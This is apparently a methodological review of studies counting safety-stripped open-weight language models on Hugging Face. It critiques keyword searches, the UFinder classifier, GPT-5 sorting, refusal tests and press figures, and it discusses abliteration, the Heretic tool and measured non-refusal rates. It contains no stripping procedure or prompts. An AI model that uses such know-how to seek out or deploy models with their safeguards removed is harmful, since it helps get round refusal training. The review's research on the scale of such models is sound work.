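The rule first kept models that people could run locally, appeared to have been modified in ways consistent with removing safeguards, and were not in a format specific to Apple computers. It then ranked the models in each family by size, with extra weight for those released in the previous six months, and took the highest-ranked. The condition about apparent modification is the main problem, because it removes the repositories that would lower the count's precision. If 3,000 of the matches were unmodified role-playing models, the rule would exclude them and the test could still give 80.0%.

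Of the 20 models tested, 15 have "abliterated" in their names and three more have "uncensored". None has "roleplay", "unlock", "freed", "unsafe" or "jailbreak". The test is good evidence that the two most explicit labels usually go with high compliance, at least among large and fairly recent models, but it offers almost no evidence about repositories counted because of the looser terms.

The other two models have none of the 18 terms in their names, so the search must have found them through their tags or cards. A search limited to names would have missed both, including the model that complied most often in the test.

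The 20 sampled models also differ from the full dataset in size and family. The most common size in the dataset is about 8 billion parameters, with roughly 1,750 repositories. Because the rule favours large models, the smallest of the 20 has 14 billion. Half of the 20 have "Qwen" in their names and only three have "Llama", although Llama accounts for about half the dataset. Sokhansanj argues that the selection covers the main families and sizes and so supports general conclusions, but also calls the results indicative. Covering the main families would help to show that stripping works on different kinds of model, but estimating what share of the matches are stripped requires random selection.

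Testing a random sample would be more work but feasible. Running all 49 prompts on 384 models would produce 18,816 responses, about 15 times the 1,225 in this test. Most of that work is avoidable, because a reader could classify many models from the card and the declared base model and run the prompts only on the doubtful ones. Even a random sample of 20 models would have helped estimate precision. If all 20 had turned out to be stripped, one could have concluded with 95% confidence that at least 86% of the 8,608 were too.

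## The 2025 lineage study that found 11,598 models

Lin and colleagues also started from search terms, but they then filtered the matches with UFinder, a classifier they trained, which uses each model's card and the models and datasets it was made from. UFinder classified 11,598 of 17,104 candidates from Hugging Face (68%) as uncensored, in data updated to 1 July 2025. The team uses "uncensored" for any model without proper safeguards, which is broader than "safety-stripped" because it includes base models that were never trained to refuse.

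### Where the candidates came from

The candidates came from four sources, which overlapped slightly:

| Source | Models |
|---|---|
| Search for 15 terms such as "uncensored" | 15,732 |
| Search for the names of 41 mainstream open models | 1,566 |
| List of uncensored models on LLM Explorer, a directory website | 352 |
| Models behind web applications that advertise uncensored services | 160 |
| Total without duplicates | 17,104 |

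The article names only three of the 15 terms: "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". For the rest it cites *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), a paper about defending models against harmful retraining. The February 2024 version lists those three plus "unfiltered", "evil" and "toxic", so up to nine of the 15 terms are unknown. Rosati's team wanted examples of harmful models and described their search as non-exhaustive. On 19 February 2024 they found 267 text-generation models for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic", 29 for "NSFW" and 21 each for "evil" and "lewd".

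It is also unclear which fields Lin and colleagues searched. They mention Hugging Face's search engine, which could mean the search of model names or the full-text search of model cards. Their search for 41 mainstream names returned only 1,566 models, although Sokhansanj found more than 4,400 Llama models among labelled repositories alone. Lin's team must have narrowed the search in a way the article doesn't describe.

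Finding the models behind web applications took the most work. The team collected 853 applications from directories of AI tools and sex chatbots and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text generation. They then looked in settings pages, user discussions and network traffic for the names of the underlying models. Like the search for mainstream names, this method can find a model that nobody has labelled as uncensored. UFinder classified 98 of the open models found this way as uncensored.

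The article doesn't report how many of those 98 models the 15 search terms found, so readers can't use them to estimate recall. If the terms had found 80, for example, recall would have been about 82% for the uncensored models that these applications use. That would still be a rough estimate of overall recall, because application developers probably favour well-known models, and recall for obscure ones could be quite different.

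Only 1,372 of the 17,104 candidates came from sources other than the keyword search, so at least 10,226 of the 11,598 models in the final count, or 88%, must have matched one of the search terms. UFinder can remove false matches, but it can't add a model that was never a candidate. The article describes the 11,598 as discovered among more than 700,000 language models on the hub, a total from June 2024, but UFinder classified only the 17,104 candidates.

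### How UFinder classifies a model

UFinder relies on a model's origins and training data. A model built from an uncensored model or trained on harmful data is probably uncensored too, even if its card doesn't mention refusals. The classifier works in four steps.

The team first built a graph with a node for each of the 17,104 models and 1,309 associated datasets. Arrows run from each parent to whatever people made from it. An arrow between models can represent fine-tuning, merging, compression, abliteration or copying. Arrows also link datasets to the models trained on them, and models to the datasets they generated.

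Second, the team used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model designed to give similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings, to convert each node's documentation into a list of 4,096 numbers. This documentation included the text of the node's card, the parents named there, and the base model and architecture named in its configuration file. The team then added a marker that distinguishes models from datasets.

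Third, a graph attention network combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, giving some neighbours more weight than others. For a node v and a neighbour u, with number lists h(v) and h(u), it computes a score:

e(v,u) = aᵀ · LeakyReLU(W · [h(v) ‖ h(u)])

The symbol ‖ joins the two lists end to end. W is a table of weights that the network learns in training. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The learned list a then reduces the result to a single number, which is higher if the network has learned that this kind of neighbour is informative about this kind of node.

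The network converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 across all the neighbours k of v:

α(v,u) = exp(e(v,u)) / Σₖ exp(e(v,k))

The node's new list is the weighted sum over its neighbours:

h′(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

Suppose a fine-tuned model has two neighbours, its base model with a score of 0 and its training dataset with a score of 2. The exponentials are 1 and about 7.4, so the base model gets a weight of 0.12 and the dataset 0.88. If the dataset consists of harmful answers, the fine-tuned model's new list will mostly reflect those answers.

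In this formula, a node's own text affects the weights but is included in the sum only if the node counts as one of its own neighbours. It presumably does, because the new list integrates the node's original features, according to the article. For a model with no recorded relatives, its own text is the only information UFinder can use.

Fourth, a small neural network converts each model's new list into two probabilities, censored and uncensored, and UFinder picks the higher. A separate network sorts datasets into three classes: censored, toxic (containing harmful content) and de-aligned (with refusals and similar responses removed). The team trained all the weights on a set of models and datasets whose labels they already had.

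The links are often missing. Of the 11,598 models, only 637 list their training datasets, and 5,294 have a configuration file. Lineage can also be misleading, because developers usually make a safe chatbot by training a base model that doesn't refuse. The article counts several such base models as uncensored, so an uncensored parent can't be enough to classify a model as uncensored. UFinder has to use the model card to determine whether later training added or removed safeguards.

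### Accuracy on labelled models

To train and test UFinder, the team assembled 1,218 uncensored and 1,218 censored models. The uncensored ones were the 352 from LLM Explorer and 866 drawn at random from models tagged "Uncensored". The censored ones came from companies and other official organisations. Two security professionals read the models' descriptions and kept only those that both agreed were described as having had safety training.

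The team split the labelled models into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. They compared UFinder with several alternatives, including a search of each model's metadata for the 15 terms and a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that read the metadata and gave a verdict. These are the results for models, leaving out those for datasets:

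| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 74.18% | 82.60% | 74.18% |
| Llama reading the metadata | 85.43% | 88.29% | 85.43% |
| Label propagation | 86.95% | 89.18% | 86.94% |
| UFinder without datasets in the graph | 98.32% | 98.33% | 98.32% |
| UFinder | 98.85% | 98.85% | 98.86% |

UFinder misclassified about 28 of 2,436 models. Much of its accuracy probably comes from the text rather than the lineage. Label propagation, which normally spreads known labels along the links without reading any text, got about one model in eight wrong. Removing the datasets from UFinder's graph caused only about 13 more errors. GraphSAGE, another type of graph network, scored 98.81% and made about one more error than UFinder's attention network, so the attention weights made almost no difference for models. They mattered more for datasets, where UFinder reached 91.35%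 and GraphSAGE 77.02%.

The comparison lacks a classifier trained on the same 4,096 numbers without links. If such a classifier had scored 98%, the lineage would have added almost nothing on this test.

### What the keyword figures imply

Lin and colleagues don't report how well keyword matching did on censored and uncensored models separately, but simple arithmetic recovers those figures. The published precision and recall can't be for uncensored models alone. Accuracy and recall are both 74.18%, and because the two classes are the same size, accuracy is the average of the shares recognised in each. If keywords had recognised 74.18% of uncensored models, they would also have recognised 74.18% of censored ones, and precision would have been 74.18% instead of the published 82.60%.

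The figures do fit if each is an average over the two classes. The article's combined results support this, because its overall recall for keyword matching, 64.85%, is exactly the average over five classes, two of models and three of datasets.

Let x and y be the numbers of models recognised in the two classes of 1,218. An accuracy of 74.18% means that x + y = 1,807. The average precision gives a second equation:

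½ · [x / (x + 1,218 − y) + y / (y + 1,218 − x)] = 0.8260

The whole numbers that fit are 1,213 and 594. Keyword matching therefore recognised 99.6% of one class and 48.8% of the other, but the equations don't show which class was which. The two possibilities would mean very different things for a count:

| | Keywords missed half the uncensored models | Keywords flagged half the censored models |
|---|---|---|
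| Uncensored models found | 594 of 1,218 | 1,213 of 1,218 |
| Censored models wrongly flagged | 5 of 1,218 | 624 of 1,218 |
| Precision for uncensored models | 99.2% | 66.0% |
| Recall for uncensored models | 48.8% | 99.6% |

The team's method of choosing the uncensored models strongly supports the right-hand column. They picked 866 of them because of the tag "Uncensored", which is one of the search terms. A search of the metadata should therefore find all 866, which alone exceeds 594. The left-hand column would be possible only if the search ignored tags, but the article elsewhere describes tags as part of the metadata.

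The terms could flag half of the censored models because companies often warn in their model cards that a model may produce toxic text or that its training data came from the unfiltered web. González and colleagues had the same problem with stock risk sections when they searched cards for software tasks.

Keywords flagged 51% of the censored models, a rate probably far above that for ordinary models. The team chose official models whose descriptions discuss safety training, and those descriptions are especially likely to mention toxicity. Most models on the hub have shorter cards or none.

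The precision of 66% also depends on the even split between the classes. If only one model in ten had been uncensored, the same error rates would have given a precision of 18%. The recall of 99.6% is high largely because the team used a search term to choose most of the models that the search was then meant to find, so this figure doesn't measure how many unlabelled models a search would miss.

The same calculation for the Llama classifier gives 1,207 and 874, but here the tags don't show which class is which. The classifier may have wrongly labelled 344 censored models as uncensored, or it may have identified the 866 tagged models and missed nearly all of those from the directory.

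UFinder's decisions on the candidates are a better guide to the precision of a real search. If it accepted all 1,372 candidates from outside the keyword search, it accepted 10,226 of the 15,732 search results, or 65%. If it accepted none of the 1,372, it accepted 74% of the search results. So UFinder rejected between about a quarter and a third of what the 15 terms returned. Sokhansanj used different terms, so these percentages can't be used to correct the count of 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, but they suggest how much a count can shrink when someone checks the matches.

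### A test set built from labels

UFinder's accuracy of 98.85% is circular in a similar way. Its main input is the text of the card, and the same file contains the uploader's tags. It's unclear from the article whether the team removed them. If they didn't, UFinder's input could include the tag that had put 866 models in the uncensored class. Even without the tag, the same word often appears elsewhere in the card.

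The two classes also differ in ways unrelated to refusals. Official organisations published the censored models and described their safety training, while hobbyists probably uploaded most of the uncensored ones. A classifier could therefore do well by learning to tell a corporate card from a hobbyist's. The test contains few difficult cases, such as a hobbyist's role-playing model that still refuses harmful requests, or a stripped model with a bland description. Such cases may be common among the roughly 14,700 candidates without a label.

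Copies could have made the test even easier, since they often reuse the original's card. If the team assigned labelled models to the five parts at random, it would often have trained UFinder on one copy and tested it on another. Keeping each family of models in a single part would have prevented this, but the team doesn't mention doing so in the article.

The errors that Lin and colleagues describe also raise doubts about the labels. They give Llama-3.2-1B as an example of a censored model that UFinder wrongly called uncensored, and say Meta had aligned it using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences. But Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the model card for the whole Llama 3.2 collection, says that the "tuned versions" use RLHF. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.2-1B*, a catalogue page, repeats this and describes the 1B model as a foundation model, meaning one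 without that tuning. UFinder may therefore have been right and the label wrong. The two annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.92), but both could have made the same mistake from reading the same card.

In another error, UFinder missed a Llama 3 model whose name ends in "instruct-uncensored", which a plain name search would have found. The team attributes the miss to the lack of both a description and recorded relatives. The model's name is not among the inputs the article lists. Adding it would be an obvious improvement, since Laufer and colleagues found no card for about a third of the hub's models.

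Lineage also caused errors. One dataset's uploader described it as uncensored, but UFinder misclassified it because it had more links to censored datasets and models than to uncensored ones. A popular dataset used mainly for ordinary models could be hard to classify for the same reason.

### The behavioural test

The team also sent harmful prompts to 106 models, 84 that they considered uncensored and 22 that they considered censored. The article's introduction calls the 84 a random sample, but the team picked only 48 of them at random, 12 for each of four development methods. They then added the base models of all 48, which included the other 36 uncensored models.

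Each model received 55 prompts, five from each of 11 categories of harm. The team searched the responses for 227 phrases typical of refusals, such as "adhere to ethical guidelines", and counted any response without one as a non-refusal. The average non-refusal rate was 69.29% for the uncensored models and 23.12% for the censored ones. The second figure is close to the 19.2% that *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports for unmodified models, though that study used different prompts and had a language model judge the answers.

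The average for censored models doesn't quite match the stated sample. Testing 22 models with five prompts per category would give 110 responses in each category. Only one of the 11 published percentages, 30.00%, is possible with 110 responses, but all 11 fit 140, which would come from 28 models. The team may have counted some base models more than once because several of the sampled models shared them. This would hardly affect the large gap between the two groups.

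Matching phrases is a crude way to detect refusals. A model can refuse in words that aren't on the list, or give a harmful answer that includes one of the phrases. The second error seems to have been common. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged 4.24. Because 5 is the maximum, at least 81% of the responses must have scored above 1, assuming the average covers all of them. The uncensored models therefore probably complied more often than the measured 69.29%.

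The results by method are more informative than the overall average because they compare models with the ones they came from:

| Method | Non-refusal, sampled models | Non-refusal, their base models |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.58% | 20.61% |
| Abliteration | 68.03% | 12.51% |
| Merging | 65.82% | 62.46% |
| Compression | 68.11% | 71.90% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration clearly removed refusals. Compression left behaviour nearly unchanged, so if a compressed copy's parent is known to be safety-stripped, the copy probably is too. Merging is less predictable. In one example from the article, merging two models with non-refusal rates of 85.45% and 47.27% produced a model with a rate of 58.18%.

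The article reports that the test confirmed all 84 models as uncensored, but it doesn't explain what a model had to do to pass. The sample also included only 12 compressed models, although compressed models make up three quarters of the total. Even if all 12 were uncensored, the share of all compressed models that are uncensored could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

The test also doesn't estimate how many uncensored models UFinder missed, because the censored models in it were parents of the sampled uncensored ones. Estimating that number would require a random sample of the roughly 5,500 candidates that UFinder rejected, and ideally another sample of derivatives that never became candidates.

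The check on datasets was smaller. The team examined 500 responses from each of ten datasets. The only one UFinder had classified as de-aligned contained no refusals, as expected. But the two toxic datasets contained an average of 96.5 refusals, more than the 58 in the censored ones. A dataset can therefore contain harmful material and still include many refusals, so training a model on it doesn't establish that the model stopped refusing.

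Independent researchers could settle some of these questions if they had the list of models. Lin and colleagues promise to release the list and their code once their article is accepted for publication. The article's submission history shows only one version, dated 18 August 2025.

### Copies, dates and growth

Two security professionals read the metadata of the 11,598 models to find out how people had made them. They identified 8,647 as compressed, 1,620 as trained or fine-tuned, 744 as merged and 548 as abliterated, with some models apparently counted under more than one method. They couldn't determine the method for 230.

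About three quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies, leaving at most 2,951 others. These include base models that never had safeguards, so the number of safety-stripped originals must be lower.

At least 2,355 of the copies, or 27%, used EXL2, AWQ or GPTQ, which are compression formats other than GGUF. A researcher who recognised copies only by their GGUF files, as in Sokhansanj's breakdown, would have mistaken these for full-size models.

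The article's date for the first 36 uncensored models, 2 March 2022, is almost certainly an artefact. Hugging Face only began storing creation dates that day, and Laufer and colleagues found that all older models have the same date. The 36 include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. The models may have reached the hub at any time up to that day, so the apparent burst of uploads is not evidence of when people began making uncensored models.

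This problem doesn't affect the later growth figures, because the hub has recorded real dates since then. The number of new uncensored models each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, equivalent to doubling roughly every five months. The article doesn't give monthly figures for originals, so repackagers could account for much of the increase. If three quarters of the March 2025 models were compressed copies, as in the whole dataset, about 220 were not.

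The team also found the "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag on 1,916 of the models (16.52%). They interpret it as a sign that Hugging Face had identified a violation of its content policy. But uploaders can set the tag themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how many models the company's moderators had caught. A count of uncensored models based on this tag alone would miss about five in six of them.

Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. The team searched five other hubs for the same owners and model names and found 3,826 of the 11,598 models, or 33%, on at least one of them. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope had 1,670. The search would have missed any copy uploaded under a different name or account. Adding up the repositories on several hubs would count many models more than once.

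## The 2026 supply-chain count of 12,360 repositories

In September 2026, 10a Labs published a larger count than either of the 2025 studies, as part of the study that recorded the spread of Heretic. The team wanted to trace what it calls a supply chain, from the developers of open-weight models, through the people who strip and repackage them, to the applications that use the results. It found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 of them are originals, and most of the rest are copies.

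### How the team collected candidates

10a Labs separated 43 strong search terms from 12 that need context. This improved on Sokhansanj's list, which gave "roleplay" and "unlock" the same weight as "abliterated". An ambiguous term can match a model with the opposite purpose. For example, the most downloaded model on the hub in Laufer and colleagues' data had "nsfw" in its name, but it was made to detect explicit images.

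Searching for the Chinese and Japanese equivalents of these terms should raise recall but may lower precision, because "uncensored" on a Chinese model card may mean only that the model discusses politically sensitive subjects.

Even a long list of search terms misses spelling errors. Triangle104's *Llama* collection of compressed models on Hugging Face had six repositories with "lorabilterated" in their names. A name search for "abliterat" would miss all six because the "l" and "i" are swapped.

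The full crawls of 15 prolific accounts reduce this problem for those accounts, but 10a Labs relied on labels for the rest of the more than 1,055 producers it counted. Recall is therefore probably higher for the 15 accounts than for the others, which would exaggerate the biggest producers' share of originals.

The crawls could also have given a rough estimate of recall. If they found 500 stripped originals, and the search terms alone would have found 400 of them, recall for those accounts would be 80%. That figure might not hold for smaller producers, who may label their work more or less often.

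### How GPT-5 sorted them

The search and the crawls returned 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them in a single pass:

| Category | Repositories | Share of candidates | Share of the 12,360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3,471 | 19.6% | 28.1% |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 | 46.1% | 66.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Datasets | 178 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False positives | 5,367 | 30.3% | Not included |

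A count of stripped models on the hub should exclude at least the 178 datasets, which leaves 12,182 repositories. The 3,471 originals, a little over a quarter of the 12,360, are a better measure of how often people strip models.

Merges are harder to classify. A merge has new weights, so it isn't a copy, and counting the 547 merges with the originals would give 4,018 newly made models. But the person who merged the models may not have removed any refusals, and a merge can refuse more often than one of its parents, as it did in an example from Lin and colleagues, so it is more cautious to leave merges out of the originals.

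About 30% of the candidates (5,367) were rejected, which is a reason to be cautious about raw search results. Lin and colleagues' classifier rejected a similar proportion. The 30% figure does not measure the precision of 10a Labs' search terms, however, because prolific accounts may also publish ordinary models, and a full crawl would return those even if they matched no term. For example, if 1,500 of the rejected candidates came only from the crawls, the search terms would have produced 3,867 false matches, not 5,367.

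Triangle104's profile had groups for role-playing models, coding models, several developers' model families and "Uncensored" models. Abliterated models also appeared in the groups for IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen, next to a mathematics model with no label in its name. Neither the account name nor the owner's grouping was enough to identify the stripped models, so somebody had to judge each repository separately.

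#### Telling originals from copies

The division between originals and copies matters most for the figure of 3,471. Hugging Face's base-model field only partly helps to separate them, because uploaders can leave it empty. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found no single reliable flag for compression, so it searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf", "gptq" and "4bit", and excluded negated forms such as "unquantized".

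GPT-5 can use more context than such a rule, but copied cards could mislead it. It would label a copy as an original if it gave more weight to Heretic's standard sentence in the copied card than to "GGUF" in the name.

Because copies outnumber originals by more than two to one, even a low error rate would inflate the number of originals. Suppose GPT-5 mistook 5% of copies for originals and 5% of originals for copies, and made no other mistakes. If O is the true number of originals and C the true number of copies, then:

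0.95 × O + 0.05 × C = 3,471

0.05 × O + 0.95 × C = 8,164

The solution is about 3,210 originals and 8,425 copies. With an error rate of 10% in each direction, there would be about 2,880 originals, 17% fewer than 10a Labs reported. The total of originals and copies would stay the same, so checking it would not reveal these errors.

The rule from *Learning From the Best* would be an easy way to test the split. Anyone with the list of 3,471 originals could search it for compression terms and read the matching cards by hand. Some matches would be correctly listed as originals, because some people strip a model and publish only a compressed version, but a large number of matches would be a reason to distrust the split.

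#### Originals without a stated method

10a Labs found no sign in the metadata of how the model was modified for 21% of the originals (about 730). Another 17% (about 590) had signs of abliteration but not of a particular tool. This second group is not much of a concern, since an uploader who writes "abliterated" has at least named a kind of modification.

In the first group, the only evidence may be a word such as "uncensored" in the name of a model that has no card. The number of originals would fall to about 3,100 if only half of this group were safety-stripped, and to about 2,740 if none were. The lower figure is a reasonable estimate of how many originals have both a label and some stated method, though it depends on GPT-5 having read the metadata correctly.

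### Growth before and after Heretic

Producers uploaded about 89 originals a month during the 22 months before the tool Heretic appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. In November 2025 they uploaded about 238, which was about 149 more than the earlier monthly average. They made 132 of that month's originals (55.5%) with Heretic, and these account for most of the initial rise.

Output continued to grow after November. At 89 a month, the first 22 months account for about 1,960 of the 3,471 originals, which leaves about 1,510 for November and the months after it. November had 238, so around 1,275 appeared in the following three and a half months or so, or about 365 a month.

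A quarterly chart could hide this growth because, as 10a Labs points out, the data for the first quarter of 2026 cover only about 2.3 months. At a constant 338 originals a month, a complete quarter would contain 1,014 and the partial one about 780, so the chart would show an apparent fall of 23%.

Heretic's automatic tags probably exaggerate the growth by making later models easier to find than earlier ones. GPT-5 may also have classified the later models more reliably, because their cards follow a template that names the modification.

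Deletions could have the same effect. If 10a Labs collected its data near the end of the period, it could count only the repositories that still existed. Owners would have had more than two years to delete models from January 2024, but only a few weeks to delete those from February 2026. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the earlier originals had disappeared by the time of the search, the true average before Heretic would have been about 119 a month. The later rate would then be 2.8 times as high rather than 3.8, which is still a large increase.

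10a Labs left out everything from before January 2024, including the first "uncensored" WizardLM and Dolphin models. The total of 12,360 therefore covers about 26 months of output rather than every such repository on the hub in March 2026.

### Who makes the copies

The 8,164 copies average 2.4 per original, but that figure describes few models well. The average falls to about 1.9 without the popular producer whose 192 originals attracted about 1,800 copies, and many originals may have no copies.

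The start and end dates of the period also affect the average, in opposite directions. If somebody compressed a 2023 model in 2024, the copy could count but the original would not, which raises the average. A model uploaded in February 2026 had little time to attract copies before the collection ended, which lowers it. The second effect could be substantial, because more than two fifths of the originals date from the last four and a half months of the period.

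The number of copies depends partly on how people arrange their files. Triangle104 usually published six compressed versions of a model, each in its own repository. 10a Labs attributes 936 copies to this account, which represent only 156 models if all of them came in sets of six. If Triangle104 had put the six files for each model in a single repository, it would have distributed the same weights but added only 156 to the count. The average would then have been 2.1 copies per original instead of 2.4.

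People don't use all the versions in a set equally, so a set of six repositories is weak evidence of six times as much demand. In Triangle104's set of six for one abliterated Llama model, two versions showed more than 100 downloads each, and none of the others showed more than 21.

Three accounts made about 4,250 of the copies, which is 52% of all copies and roughly a third of the 12,360 repositories. Any trend in the total therefore partly reflects the habits of these accounts. If one of them paused for a month, or began putting several files in each repository, the total would grow more slowly even if people were stripping models as fast as before.

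This kind of concentration also occurs among other models. In the data from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, lmstudio-community, which repackages models in compressed form for a desktop program, had 16.4% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. 10a Labs' 52% is a share of repositories, not downloads, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which market is more concentrated.

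10a Labs also repeats the mistake about the "top 5%" of providers from the abstract of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and it misreports those providers' 60% share of downloads as a share of models.

10a Labs could not identify the base model for 6.3% of the entries, mostly copies of models with custom names and no base-model metadata. Names can be inconsistent even within one set. Triangle104 published six versions of an "uncensored" Llama model, five with another account's name as a prefix and one without it, so a program that grouped copies by exact name would treat them as versions of two different models.

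### How far errors could move the total

10a Labs acknowledges that it ran the classifier only once, did not compare the results with human judgements and did not measure precision or recall. It also did not send harmful prompts to a sample of the models it counted, as Lin and colleagues did. The size of the error is therefore unknown, but error rates from other studies can show how sensitive the total is to classification errors.

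Language models can easily flag too many cases. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a model to 2,977 British police incident logs, and the model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of incidents. Correcting for the model's errors with a sample that people had reviewed lowered the estimate to 22.9%. If 10a Labs' total shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 9,630.

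A more careful calculation needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of relevant candidates that the classifier accepts, and specificity is the share of irrelevant candidates that it rejects. The accepted candidates consist of the relevant ones that it recognised and the irrelevant ones that it let through. Solving for the true share of relevant candidates gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a standard formula in epidemiology:

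true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

GPT-5 accepted 12,360 of 17,727 candidates, or 69.7%. The table applies three pairs of error rates to this figure. The first comes from a 2026 paper on AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* tested whether GPT-5.4, a later model, could recognise similar points in different reviews of scientific papers, using 164 pairs with known answers. The second comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a large count of security flaws in skills, which are packages that give AI agents extra abilities. The study included a check of 200 skills. The third pair is invented and represents a classifier that accepts nearly anything with a suggestive label.

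| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant candidates | Total if the search found 80% | Total if the search found 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of reviews | 87.1% | 96.8% | 14,050 | 17,560 | 28,100 |
| Flaws in agent skills | 82.5% | 94.2% | 14,770 | 18,460 | 29,530 |
| Lenient classifier | 98% | 70% | 10,360 | 12,950 | 20,710 |

The total rises in the first two rows because about 80% of the candidates belong in the count, so a classifier that misses one in eight of those leaves out far more than it wrongly adds. The same error rates have little effect when relevant items are rarer. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the correction raised the share of flawed skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because missed flaws and false alarms almost cancelled out.

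In the third row, the accepted repositories have a precision of about 82%, so around 2,200 of the 12,360 do not belong. The corrected count is only about 2,000 lower, because even the lenient classifier misses a few relevant candidates.

To account for repositories that the search missed, the last two columns divide the count by assumed search recalls of 80% and 50%. These assumptions change the total more than the choice of classifier does.

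None of the rows is a real estimate for 10a Labs. The first two use error rates from tasks that have little in common with reading model cards, and the first uses a different version of GPT. The rates are also likely to vary within the 17,727 candidates. The correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* assumes the same sensitivity and specificity throughout the data, which would be a poor assumption here because one model may have a long template describing its modification and another only a name.

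The correction also becomes unreliable if the classifier is weak. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), small errors in the measured rates have large effects when the formula's denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 40%, the formula gives about 8,620 relevant candidates, and raising specificity by five percentage points adds more than 1,800. In the first row of the table, lowering specificity by five points changes the result by only about 230.

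10a Labs could replace the borrowed rates by having reviewers check two random samples, one from the accepted candidates and one from the rejected ones. If the reviewers found that 5% of the accepted repositories did not belong and 5% of the rejected ones did, the correction would remove 618 repositories and add 268, leaving a total of about 12,010. González and colleagues checked 366 models by hand in a similar way, so the method is practical on this hub.

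Checking the uploaders' descriptions would require running the models. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one model takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, installing all 12,182 model repositories would take at least 85 days of continuous work, while a random sample of 384 would take at least 64 hours. The sample could include originals, merges and copies in fixed proportions, so that the many copies would not leave too few originals and merges.

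### What removals do to a repeat count

After 10a Labs finished collecting data, the Triangle104 account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. Anyone who repeated the search with the same terms, dates and classifier would not find the account's 936 copies. If nothing else had changed, the total would fall from 12,360 repositories to 11,424, the number of copies from 8,164 to 7,228, and the average number of copies per original from 2.4 to 2.1.

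The number of merges might also fall, since Triangle104 had a group for "Personal Merges", but the number of originals would probably change little. A repeat count could therefore show a drop of nearly 8% in the total, and someone who looked only at the total might conclude that people were losing interest in stripped models.

10a Labs writes that the copies persist downstream. People who downloaded the files before the removal can keep them or upload them elsewhere. But a search of Hugging Face would find only copies under other accounts, and those would look like new activity because they would have new owners and later creation dates.

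A chart made after the removal of Triangle104's account would also show fewer copies in the months when the account was active, so growth since then would look steeper than in a chart from March 2026. Many of the models in the account's collection belong to the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families, which Meta released in 2024. Comparing the last month of the old chart with the first month of a new one would mix real growth with the effect of the missing account.

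Hugging Face also removes individual models, and may be more likely to remove those with explicit names. In early October 2026, the company took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Other modified models from the same creator stayed up, including one whose files users can access only after accepting certain conditions. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and not others that advertised similar uses.

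If moderators act mainly on explicit names, removals will affect labelled models more than unlabelled ones. Creators may also respond by choosing blander names. Both would reduce a label-based count, though blander names would not reduce the number of models available.

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by keeping the full list of repositories from each search, with the date they last found each one. They could then report how many repositories they had ever found, how many still existed and how many were new. The removal of Triangle104 would leave the first figure at 12,360 and lower the second by 936. Renamed accounts would need a separate check, because their models would otherwise be counted as both removals and new uploads.

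## Tag counts in the press and in a running catalogue

Most people who hear how many safety-stripped models exist get a round number from a news story or a briefing, not from a study such as 10a Labs' count of 12,360 repositories. These numbers range from more than 5,000 to more than 15,000 for mid-2026. The three lower figures came with no explanation of how the models were counted. The highest comes from a catalogue that uses "abliterated" much more broadly than the other sources do.

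### Where the figures come from

On 31 May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. In the next sentence, NPR cites NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, but only for the finding that abliterated models outnumber models stripped by other methods, not for these counts. NPR writes that Hugging Face "lists" the 6,000, which suggests that somebody searched the site, but it doesn't say what the search was or when it was run.

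NCITE's own figure is lower. In an article dated 3 September about a demonstration for Congress, NCITE (2026) wrote that no abliterated model existed in 2023 and that more than 5,000 exist now. The article doesn't explain how NCITE got this number. An April announcement by NCITE (2026) refers readers to a brief on censored, uncensored and abliterated models, but the September article doesn't cite that brief as the source of the number.

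NCITE's "more than 5,000" is consistent with NPR's "over 6,000", but it is an odd choice three months later. NCITE may have reused an older figure. If NPR's total grew steadily from 600 at the end of 2024, it passed 5,000 around the end of February 2026, shortly before NCITE's April workshop.

The July figure comes from Stokel-Walker's article in the online publication Transformer, which reported more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The article appeared on 11 November, so the number was already about four months old, and the sentence containing it has no link or attribution. A day later, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) repeated the number in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* and credited Transformer, so both articles report the same count.

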